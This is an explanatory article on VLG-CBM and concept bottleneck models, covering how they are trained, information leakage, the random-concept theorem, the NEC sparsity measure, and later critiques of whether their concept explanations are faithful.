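# VLG-CBM and the training of faithful concept bottleneck models

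## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why were its explanations doubted?

VLG-CBM (Vision-Language-Guided Concept Bottleneck Model) is a method for training image classifiers whose decisions a person can trace to named visual features. Such a classifier, called a concept bottleneck model, first scores an image for concepts such as "yellow head" or "webbed feet", then picks a class from those scores alone. Divyansh Srivastava, Ge Yan and Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng of the University of California San Diego introduced the method in *VLG-CBM*, a 2024 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

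Weng has presented the work to the public mainly in terms of trust. Bruch's *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand* quotes her describing ordinary neural networks as "black boxes" that are accurate but give no insight into why they reach a decision. VLG-CBM, she says, "ensures that its reasoning matches what a human would actually see", and a cap on the number of concepts behind each prediction keeps the model from relying on "hidden data correlations". A US National Science Foundation award helped fund the research. Its wider aims, according to UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, include simpler debugging and safer use of AI in fields such as healthcare and driving.

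"Ensures" is a strong word here. Concept bottleneck models had provided readable explanations for their predictions since 2020, but by 2021 other researchers had found that the concept names could be a poor guide to the information the models used.

### From a photograph to a species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the concept bottleneck model (CBM) its name, reviving an older idea from face and animal recognition. Take a photograph $x$ of a red-headed woodpecker. A backbone $\phi$, usually a large pretrained network, turns the photograph into a list of numbers $z = \phi(x)$, its features. The features hold a great deal about the picture, but a person cannot read them. The concept bottleneck layer (CBL), written $g$, converts them into one score per named concept: a number for "a red head", another for "a rosy breast", and so on. A final layer $h$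 receives only these scores and turns them into one score per species, and the species with the highest score is the prediction. The whole model is

$$\hat{y} = h(g(\phi(x))).$$

In VLG-CBM's formal description, both later stages are linear, with $g(z) = W_c z$ and $h(g(z)) = W_F\, g(z) + b_F$. Because the final layer is linear, each class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a constant from $b_F$. Concept $i$ contributes its score times its weight, $g_i(z) \cdot (W_F)_{ji}$, to class $j$. If "a red head" scores 2.5 on the photograph and has a weight of 0.8 for the red-headed woodpecker, it adds 2.0 to that species' total. A negative score on a concept with a negative weight also adds to the total, so the absence of a feature can count in a species' favour.

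The same structure lets a person overrule a concept. If shadow hides the bird's head and the score for "a red head" comes out too low, the user can enter a higher value, and the final layer recomputes the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on two tasks. When the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, correcting two of them cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The second task was identifying birds in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. Corrections also helped there, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The bottleneck somewhat reduced accuracy on the birds. The best CBM misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, against 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts.

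The two stages can be trained in three ways, and the choice turned out to matter a good deal. *Joint* training fits both stages together, balancing concept errors against class errors. *Sequential* training fits the concept stage first, freezes it, and then fits the final stage on its scores. *Independent* training fits the final stage on human concept labels, so that stage receives the concept stage's scores only at test time.

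### Replacing the human labels

Each of these schemes needs someone to label the concepts present in the training images. CUB, a fairly small dataset, has labels for 312 attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million judgements in total. These labels were noisy enough that Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they marked every crow as black-winged. Labelling 4,500 concepts in ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, would take billions of judgements.

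*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced LF-CBM, a method that doesn't need the human labels. Weng's group developed both LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, with Weng as senior author of both papers, and much of VLG-CBM seems intended to fix problems in the earlier method. LF-CBM has four steps.

The method first uses GPT-3 to list the features most important for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, phrases that match none of the training images well, and phrases too close to a class name, which would make the explanations circular.

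That last test uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one space so that their similarity can be computed. CLIP also provides the substitute for human labels. For every training image $x_i$ and concept $t_j$, the second step records the similarity $P_{i,j} = E_I(x_i) \cdot E_T(t_j)$, where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. It also stores the backbone's features for each image.

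The third step trains the CBL to reproduce CLIP's pattern. For each concept there are now two lists of numbers running over the training images: the CBL's scores, $q$, and CLIP's similarities, $p$. Training maximises

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, p) = \frac{\bar{q}^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{p}^{\,3} \rVert},$$

where the bar means that each list has been shifted and scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Cubing the entries gives the most weight to images on which the concept responds strongly. A concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images drops out.

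The final layer is trained last, using the class labels and a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the penalty so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

LF-CBM was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet, where its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. On CUB, its accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 76.7%. For one photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the concept "a red head" contributed most to the correct answer, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also contributed. *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024) presented LF-CBM as an answer to both the cost of labels and the loss of accuracy. *CI-CBM* (Javadi, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to models that learn new classes over time and replaces CLIP with a newer image-text model.

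Srivastava and colleagues compare VLG-CBM with LF-CBM and two other methods that rely on CLIP. One of these is LaBo. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes how LaBo extracts short phrases from 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, then keeps a subset that distinguishes the classes and covers varied aspects of their appearance. LaBo uses CLIP's similarity between image and phrase directly as the concept score, so only the final linear layer needs training.

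*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LM4CV, a method that aims to use as few concepts as possible. It trains a small set of vectors in CLIP's space to separate the classes, then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase from a GPT-3 list. With 32 phrases, it reached 60% accuracy on the 200 bird species. Its dense final layer connects every phrase to every species.

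### Names that do not match the picture

The first problem Srivastava and colleagues tried to fix is that concept scores in these models are often wrong about the image. Some could not be right, because LF-CBM's vocabulary included concepts like "loud music", which no photograph can show. CLIP still returns a similarity for any phrase and any image, and "loud music" is presumably closer to a picture of a concert stage than to one of a glacier. A phrase like that can pass the filters, help to separate the classes, and then appear in an explanation as though the model had detected a sound.

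Other concepts can be seen in some images but are absent from the one being classified. Oikarinen and colleagues had already listed incorrect concept scores among their model's types of error. In one case, LF-CBM classified a picture of a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, after giving "a hat" a score of 2.70. When the researchers manually set that score to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer". Srivastava and colleagues show similar mismatches for LM4CV and attribute them to its small vocabulary, which means the same few phrases are used for very different images. Their side-by-side examples cover only a handful of pictures, too few to measure how common the fault is.

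The problem can also arise with human labels. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined CBMs trained on the CUB labels. They used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel matters to an output, to find which parts of the image determined the concept scores. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" did not pick out the leg. The researchers acknowledge that saliency maps may be unreliable. But the labels also did little to make the models use the right part of the image. After the majority vote, all crows share one set of attributes, so a network that recognises a crow from its overall shape can predict its wing colour without using the wing pixels. To address this, VLG-CBM labels each image with an object detector and counts a concept as present only if the detector locates it in the image.

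### Scores that carry more than their names

The second fault is information leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class that the concepts' names do not convey. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this on the knee x-rays by training CBMs with one concept in the bottleneck instead of ten. They compared each model with an oracle, a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. A model that passes on only the concept should do about as well as the oracle. The jointly trained models did far better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, against 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracle. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so predictions from a single score were nearly as accurate as predictions from ten.

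Joint training encourages this leakage because errors on the final grade also shape the concept stage. Margeloiu and colleagues saw no such incentive in sequential training, where the concept stage is trained without the final task. A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential models leak as well. Their model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their true values gave no information about parity, and a classifier built on them should have been right half the time. The sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time.

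This works because the scores are real numbers. A score for "is 4" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and some digits lie nearer to it than others. In this dataset, that distance happened to correlate (−0.72) with position along the main direction in which the images vary, and that position is enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. The second stage only had to learn how the scores ordered the digits. Rounding the scores to yes or no does not necessarily fix this, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect.

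The digit example is contrived, and its 69% figure is not an estimate of the leakage in a bird classifier. But LF-CBM and VLG-CBM also use real-valued concept scores and fit the final layer afterwards, which is the setup that produced the leakage, and they have hundreds or thousands of concepts, while the digit model had two. Yan and colleagues found that a model using 512 random words classified the CUB birds as well as one using 512 phrases from GPT-3. Srivastava and colleagues later explained this result with a theorem about untrained concept layers.

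Leakage also undermines correcting concept scores by hand. If a score carries useful information beyond its named concept, replacing it with the concept's true value discards that information. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2020 in an x-ray model whose joint training put too little weight on the concepts. Its predictions got slightly worse when they gave it the true concept values.

### Two senses of "faithful"

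Srivastava and colleagues call their method faithful, a word that covers two requirements. A concept is faithful if its score tracks whether the thing it names is in the image. An explanation is faithful if the concepts it lists account for the model's decision. These requirements need different tests, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, found no standard protocol for measuring either leakage or the match between concepts and images.

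In the strainer example, setting the score for "a hat" to zero changed the model's answer, so the concept did drive the prediction. An explanation that named it would have been accurate about the model but false about the picture.

An explanation can also mislead even when every concept score is correct. Suppose a bird classifier adds up thirty concept scores for each species but shows the user only the top five. The other twenty-five may have determined the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much such lists omit by keeping only the five largest weights for each class in models trained on CUB. This changed LF-CBM's prediction on 49.21% of the images and VLG-CBM's on 0.12%. The VLG-CBM result is almost guaranteed, because they had trained its final layer to use about five concepts per class. The test doesn't measure whether those five scores are correct or whether they contain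 other information. A score for "a red head" can be high for every red-headed bird and low for every other, yet still differ slightly between species in a way that the final layer uses to tell them apart.

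## Why can a model with random concepts still classify well, and how can that be limited?

A concept score is a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Given enough different sums, the final layer can recover the features, regardless of how the concepts are named. Srivastava and colleagues formalized this in a theorem about the random CBL, a concept bottleneck layer with random, untrained weights.

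For example, a backbone might have only two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the best score for some species might be $3z_1 + z_2$. A concept layer could then score "webbed feet" as $g_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and "loud music" as $g_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Since $2g_1 + g_2 = 3z_1 + z_2$, a final layer with weights 2 and 1 reproduces the species score on every image. Swapping the two concept names would change the explanation but not the predictions.

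A copy made from only one of the concepts is imperfect. If the two features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the best copy from $g_1$ alone is $2g_1$, which differs from the target by $z_1 - z_2$ and has a mean squared error of 2. The best copy from $g_2$ alone has an error of 8. The average error is 5, which is half of $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, the squared length of the target's weights. One concept out of two therefore captures half of the target on average, and the theorem extends this to any number of features.

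### The theorem and its proof

Let the backbone produce $d$ features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which must be positive definite, and let the CBL have $k$ concepts whose weights $W_c$ come independently from a standard normal distribution. Pick any linear score on the features, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$. The final layer makes the best copy it can from the concept scores, $\tilde f(z) = \tilde w^\top W_c z + \tilde b$. Theorem 4.1 bounds $E(k)$, the mean squared difference between the two, averaged over random draws of $W_c$:

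$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2, & k < d \\[2mm] 0, & k \ge d. \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$, the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. A classifier with many classes has one such score per class, and the errors add up across classes.

The proof reduces the problem to least squares. A suitable $\tilde b$ removes any difference in the averages of $f$ and $\tilde f$, which leaves

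$$\lVert \Sigma^{1/2}(W_c^\top \tilde w - w) \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lambda_{\max}\, \lVert W_c^\top \tilde w - w \rVert_2^2 .$$

As $\tilde w$ varies, $W_c^\top \tilde w$ can equal any linear combination of the $k$ random directions. The minimum of the right-hand side is therefore $\lambda_{\max}$ times the squared distance from $w$ to the subspace those directions span. Normally distributed weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so we can find the average squared distance by fixing the subspace and rotating $w$ at random. The squared length of a randomly rotated vector is, on average, spread evenly over its $d$ coordinates. The subspace covers $k$ of them, so the error is the remaining fraction of the squared length, $1 - k/d$. When $k$ reaches $d$, the random directions span the whole space with probability 1, and the error is zero.

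The zero-error case requires $d$ linearly independent rows in $W_c$, which a carefully trained CBL can have, just as a random one can. This also helps explain the earlier finding by Yan and colleagues that random words classified birds as well as phrases from GPT-3. CLIP's similarity score between an image and a word is a linear function of the image features, so a large enough set of unrelated words gives the final layer much the same information as a set of relevant ones.

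Fewer than $d$ concepts may be enough. If the features occupy only an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $d$ dimensions, $m$ random scores suffice to reconstruct each image's features exactly, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit formula for a final classifier that does so. Real features probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, so recovering them from random scores may take a nonlinear classifier.

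Their experiments used linear ones, and the random scores still worked. Schmalwasser and colleagues placed random layers of increasing size on frozen backbones for CUB and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. As the layers grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and the error in reconstructing the features fell. Trained models, including LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, did only slightly better than random layers with the same number of concepts. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts mean anything, at least when the classifier can use all of them for each class.

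### Counting the concepts that each class uses

Srivastava and colleagues' response is to limit how many concepts each class can draw on. The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class. For a final layer $W_F$ with $C$ classes, and with $\lVert W_F \rVert_0$ as the count of all its nonzero weights, it is

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_F \rVert_0}{C}.$$

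If three classes have 4, 5 and 6 nonzero weights, NEC is $(4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5$. NEC is an average, so it doesn't cap the number of nonzero weights for any single class. In VLG-CBM models trained at NEC 5 on CUB and on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, most classes had around five nonzero weights and a few had more.

To reach a chosen NEC, the researchers train the final layer repeatedly under a penalty on its weights. They start with a penalty so strong that nearly all weights are zero, then lower it through 50 values to one five-hundredth of its starting level. This produces a series of increasingly dense layers, called a regularisation path. They take the layer whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the NEC matches exactly. In a dense final layer like LM4CV's, every class uses every concept, so an NEC of 5 allows only five concepts for the entire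 dataset.

ANEC-5 is the accuracy at NEC 5, a value chosen so that a person could easily check every concept behind a decision. ANEC-avg is the mean accuracy over NEC 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

The main evidence that a low NEC limits leakage is a plot of accuracy against NEC on CIFAR-10. At a large NEC, a random CBL nearly matched the best accuracy of any model. As NEC decreased, the random CBL's accuracy fell quickly and LF-CBM's also began to fall, while VLG-CBM's barely changed. At NEC 5, the random CBL classified 67.55% of images correctly and VLG-CBM classified 88.55% correctly, almost the same as its average of 88.63% over the six NEC levels.

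Other groups have adopted NEC, sometimes in a different form. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports accuracy at limits from 5 to 100 concepts, but one of its comparisons limits LF-CBM by keeping only the highest concept scores for each image. With five scores kept, LF-CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 39.7% to 25.0%. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaces NEC with the number of contributing concepts, counted for each decision instead of each class. One reason to count this way is that at NEC 5, a model with two classes can use at most ten concepts in total, however varied its images are.

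### From the theorem to the measure

The theorem motivates NEC but doesn't prove that a low NEC prevents leakage. It gives an upper bound on the error, which guarantees a small error when $k$ is large but doesn't rule out a small error when $k$ is small. If the features vary mostly along a few directions, a handful of random scores could give an error far below the bound.

The theorem also assumes that the final layer uses all $k$ random concepts. A model at NEC 5 uses five per class, chosen from a pool of hundreds or thousands, and the five can differ between classes. Classifying well with the most useful five from a large pool is much easier than with five chosen at random. The classifier also doesn't have to match the original class scores closely, since it only needs to give the right class the highest score.

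A model can have a low NEC even if its concept scores don't measure the concepts they are named after. Imagine a CBL with 200 scores, each of which copies an ordinary network's output for one bird species but has a name such as "yellow head". The final layer needs only one nonzero weight per class, so NEC is 1 and accuracy matches the ordinary network's, even though every concept score is a species score. Training on concept labels helps prevent this, but labels that depend on the class encourage the scores to encode species. De Santis and colleagues attribute remaining leakage in VLG-CBM to such labels, because its detector searches each training image only for concepts listed under that image's class.

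The case for NEC is therefore empirical, and the results are mixed. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) repeated the random-concept test with a pool of 60 concepts and found that a stronger sparsity penalty generally lowered accuracy, in line with the CIFAR-10 curve. It also notes that sparsity can't stop a class from using concepts that belong to other classes. Some leakage clearly remains in Srivastava and colleagues' own results. A random layer reached 67.55% accuracy on ten classes, far above the 10% expected from guessing. On CUB, with a backbone already trained on those birds, a random layer still reached 68.91% at NEC 5. A low NEC makes meaningless concepts less useful, but ANEC-5 is not a leakage-free measure of accuracy.

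There is stronger evidence that limiting NEC can keep explanations complete. It comes from Srivastava and colleagues' pruning test on CUB, which also covered LaBo and LM4CV. The table shows the share of predictions that changed when each class kept only its five largest weights.

| Model | Final layer before pruning | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | trained at NEC 5 | 0.12% |
| LF-CBM | sparse, no fixed NEC | 49.21% |
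| LaBo | no fixed NEC | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | dense | 98.34% |

For the other three models, a list of the top five concepts leaves out much of what determined the answer. VLG-CBM's figure is low because it was trained at NEC 5, and any of the methods would do well after the same training.

The researchers retrained the other methods at NEC 5 for a few example photographs. Contributions from outside the top five shrank to almost nothing, but the concepts didn't become more sensible. LaBo's explanation for one bird photograph now rested partly on a "series of high, thin 'peeps'". *Clarity* (2026) makes the more general point that a model can be both accurate and sparse while relying on semantically wrong concepts.

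### Measuring leakage directly

NEC counts weights and never examines what a score contains. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured the contents with information theory. Entropy, $H(y)$, is the uncertainty about $y$, and mutual information, $I(c; y)$, is the amount by which knowing $c$ reduces it. Write $c_i$ for the true value of a concept, $\hat c_i$ for the model's score and $y$ for the class. A value $c$ removes the share $u(c) = I(c; y)/H(y)$ of the uncertainty about the class. Concept-task leakage is the amount by which the score's share exceeds the true value's, or zero if it doesn't:

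$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\{0,\; u(\hat c_i) - u(c_i)\}.$$

Interconcept leakage is the corresponding excess between two concepts. With $r(a, b) = I(a; b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$ as the measure of how much two values reveal about each other, it is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; r(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\}.$$

One of their toy tasks has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if either is present. Suppose the concepts are independent and each is present half the time. A model scores concept 1 at 0.9 when it is present, at 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and at 0.1 when neither is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model is always right about concept 1. But the score also reveals the final answer, which is yes unless the score is 0.1. The true value of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer and the score removes all of it, so CTL is 0.62. If the model's score for concept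 2 is a plain yes or no, ICL is 0.41, even though the true concepts are independent.

Ordinary accuracy measurements don't reveal this kind of difference. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic data with concept accuracies of 99.3% and 99.5% and task accuracies of 99.0% and 99.1%. They then replaced all concept scores with the true values and compared each model with a final classifier trained on true concepts. One model matched that classifier's accuracy, and the other fell 30 percentage points short. The leakage scores already distinguished the two models before this test. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 (0.72 on CUB). The correlation for ICL was somewhat weaker on most datasets.

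*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) applied both scores to a classifier of illustrated news articles. The two kinds of leakage tended to occur in the same concepts, and poorly detected concepts had more task leakage.

Both formulas are hard to use in practice because they need the true concept values, which most datasets don't have. Methods like LF-CBM and VLG-CBM exist because of this gap. NEC can be calculated from the final layer of any model, which probably explains much of its appeal.

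### Wrong concepts and leaking concepts

A concept layer can predict concepts inaccurately or leak information, and either problem can occur without the other. Schmalwasser and colleagues define a faithful layer as one that minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task's images. The definition does not consider how the final layer uses the scores. They tested it on synthetic images of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, for which they knew every concept. For each concept layer they compared two final classifiers, one trained on the scores and one that applied the correct rule from concepts to classes.

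A layer trained on true labels made no concept errors, yet a published leakage measure still gave 0.56 (zero means no leakage) for the trained classifier. A layer trained on abstract patterns got the concepts wrong 23% of the time on the task images, but leakage under the correct rule was zero. That rule is fixed, so its leakage is zero by definition, and only the first result, leakage without concept errors, is an experimental finding.

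VLG-CBM's trained classifier was right on nearly every image, but applying the correct rule to the same concept scores gave only 4% accuracy, compared with just under 3% for guessing. LF-CBM with CLIP labels reached 54% under that rule. VLG-CBM's final layer had learned to extract the classes from scores that were useless as concepts, much as it can from random scores.

The kind of error in the labels explains this. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the true labels at random, the concept layer still learned the concepts almost perfectly, because random mistakes average out in training. But the layer learns mistakes that follow the image's features, so if a labeller reports a boat whenever it finds water, the layer learns to do the same.

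The 4% comes from images of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, so it is not an estimate for photographs of birds. VLG-CBM's detector learned from natural images, and Schmalwasser and colleagues blame its failure on the unfamiliar shapes and backgrounds. On these images, its errors were slightly less correlated with the features than the errors of the two alternatives, CLIP and DINOv3. But all three labellers also made systematic errors on CUB's bird photographs, across the 50 concepts the researchers checked.

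### Does a bottleneck have to be free of leakage?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Concept training rewards a score for predicting its concept, which makes the score *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information about the concept. The objective does not require the score to be *minimal*, meaning that it contains only that information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Capping the number of scores each class uses does not address this problem, because each score can still hold extra information.

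For the same reason, correcting a score by hand is awkward. To tell the model that a red head is present, the user has to choose a number, but "present" doesn't determine one if the score also varies with other properties of the image. The usual convention, from Koh and colleagues, is to insert the 95th percentile of the score's values for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Almudévar and colleagues propose penalizing the extra information in each score during training.

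*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should not always be removed, because most real concept sets are incomplete and a model without leakage must then lose accuracy. For example, if the list of concepts for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to pure concept values cannot reliably recognise a reptile. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes keeping the leakage but controlling where the leaked information goes. Leakage is *benign* when each concept's representation splits into a part that holds the concept, which a user can change, and a remainder that supplies the information missing from the vocabulary.

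The supporting experiment used CUB with only 22 of its 112 concepts. A leaky model, with 500 unnamed values in its bottleneck alongside those 22 concepts, was trained to predict well even after a user has set every concept correctly. It classified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for a model with almost no leakage. The two models recognised the named concepts about equally well, and the leaky model made better use of corrections. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the other model's top five, close to the 4.45 shared by two training runs of the model with little leakage. Without the training for corrected concepts, the leaky model's overlap was 2.01.

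Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the vocabulary is incomplete, and that leakage may make it easier for models to exploit spurious correlations. The experiment is good evidence that a leaky model can remain accurate and correctable, but much weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful. The overlap covers only the five largest weights, and the 500 unnamed values must account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy. A user reading the named concepts would see a sensible but partial account of the decision, and could not tell which birds the model had recognised by other means.

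## How does VLG-CBM learn its concepts, and how well does it work?

VLG-CBM uses its object detector only during training. The finished model is an ordinary CBM, so what its scores mean depends on what the concept layer learned from the detector's labels.

### From a photograph of a bobolink to a trained model

Training starts with a list of candidate concepts for each of the 200 species in CUB. Srivastava and colleagues get these lists from a language model, using the same method as LF-CBM. The list for the bobolink, an American songbird, might contain "black head and back", "small round body" and "distinctive song".

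For every training photograph of a bobolink, the method passes this list to Grounding DINO, a grounded object detector that takes an image and a phrase and returns boxes where it finds what the phrase describes, each with a confidence score. For example, it might draw a box around the bird's upper body for "black head and back", with confidence 0.42, and another for "distinctive song", with confidence 0.08. The method keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.15, so the photograph gets a label of 1 for "black head and back" and 0 for "distinctive song". It also gets a 0 for every concept that appears only on other species' lists. After labeling all the images, the method drops any concept that has no remaining boxes in the training set.

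The concept layer $g$ then learns to predict the labels from the backbone's features. With $o_i$ as the list of labels for image $x_i$, and $D'$ as the labelled dataset, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CBL}} = \frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D'|} \mathrm{BCE}\big(g(\phi(x_i)),\, o_i\big).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. For one concept with score $s$ and label $o$, it equals $-o\log\sigma(s) - (1-o)\log(1-\sigma(s))$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the label is 1 and 2.13 if it is 0. Because most concepts are absent from most images, Srivastava and colleagues also rescale the loss to offset the shortage of positive labels.

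For some training images, the method crops the photograph to one randomly chosen box, such as the one around the bobolink's head and back, and labels the crop with only that box's concept. The concept layer's training uses box positions only in this step. The labels for an uncropped photograph show that a black head and back are present but not where they are, so the layer can still predict the label from any other part of the picture.

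After this stage the concept layer is frozen. The method rescales its scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set, and fits the final layer to the species labels $y$ in the original dataset $D$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{CE}\big(h(g(\phi(x))),\, y\big) + \lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W_F\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert W_F\rVert_1\Big].$$

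CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted and true species. The term in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty on the final layer's weights. Its absolute-value part, $\lVert W_F\rVert_1$, pushes many weights to exactly zero, and its squared part discourages large ones. Raising $\lambda$ lowers NEC.

For one photograph of a bobolink at NEC 5, the concept "black v on the back" contributed 4.30 to the score for the correct answer, "black and white striped head" 1.94 and "black head and back" 0.27. All the other concepts together added about 0.1. A person can check this explanation in a few seconds, provided that each concept's score measures what its name describes.

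### Labels that depend on the species

A concept is labeled 0 if the detector searched for it and didn't find it, or if the detector never searched for it. Suppose the list for the red-headed woodpecker includes "a red head", while the list for another red-headed bird has only "bright crimson crown". The detector never searches photographs of the other bird for "a red head", so they all get a 0 for that concept even when the red head is clearly visible. If the concept layer correctly gives such a photograph a score of 2, it incurs the loss of 2.13. Training therefore pushes the layer to distinguish the woodpecker's red head from those of other birds.

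If a concept is on only one species' list and the detector finds it in every photograph of that species, the concept label is identical to the species label.

Separate lists also produce near-duplicate phrases. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise VLG-CBM and LaBo for these duplicates, which they consider inefficient and a possible source of leakage. Because the searches are class-specific, "a red head" and "bright crimson crown" have positive labels on different birds even though they describe nearly the same thing. The model therefore has to learn a difference that isn't clear from their wording.

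The searches are class-specific to save computation. De Santis and colleagues estimate that running the detector on every ImageNet photograph for every concept would take about 300 GPU-days. CUB is much smaller, so they ran the full search there to test how much the class-specific searches matter.

They first replaced the concepts with random words and kept the original labelling procedure. The model still came close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network, and only one or two concepts per prediction made up 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. Neither the meaning of the words nor the limit on their number had much effect. They then had the detector search every image for every concept. Accuracy fell substantially for both random words and real concepts, and with few concepts the real ones were only slightly better. With about five real concepts per decision, the model classified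 69.12% of the birds correctly, compared with 76.67% for the unrestricted network.

This experiment is the most direct evidence against VLG-CBM's central claim. De Santis and colleagues, who developed a competing method that leaves unlabelled image-concept pairs out of the loss, excluded the original VLG-CBM from their main comparison because they considered it effectively a black box. That judgment goes slightly further than the experiment supports, since a model trained with real phrases could still learn some of them properly. But the experiment does show that VLG-CBM's accuracy on CUB, even at a very low NEC, can't be used as evidence that it did.

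The version that searched for every concept also had trouble learning them. De Santis and colleagues used the detector's labels to measure how often a test image with a concept scored higher for that concept than an image without it. The average was 62.03%, where 50% is chance, and the worst tenth of the concepts averaged 45.60%. Either the labels were noisy or a backbone trained to tell species apart had discarded the details needed to predict the labels.

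Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested leakage by comparing predictions from a model's concept scores with predictions from the true concepts. They found that VLG-CBM had 92% leakage on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, but little on CUB or on Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes where VLG-CBM also classified poorly. The CUB result seems to conflict with the random-word experiment. A likely explanation is that CUB's true attributes already identify the species almost completely. The test counts leakage only when the concept scores predict better than the true concepts, so it could show little leakage on CUB even if the scores encode the species rather than the concepts.

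### How accurate is the detector?

Srivastava and colleagues checked the detector against human labels for CUB. They ran it on the attributes from the original CBM work and averaged its precision (the share of its positive labels that are correct) and its recall (the share of real instances that it finds).

| Confidence threshold | Precision | Recall | VLG-CBM accuracy on CUB at NEC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
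| 0.10 | 0.715 | 0.993 | 75.75% |
| 0.15 | 0.716 | 0.969 | 75.75% |
| 0.20 | 0.712 | 0.871 | 75.73% |

At the chosen threshold of 0.15, the detector misses about 3% of real instances, and about 28% of its positive labels are wrong. Srivastava and colleagues consider this precision high enough and think the false positives have minimal effect.

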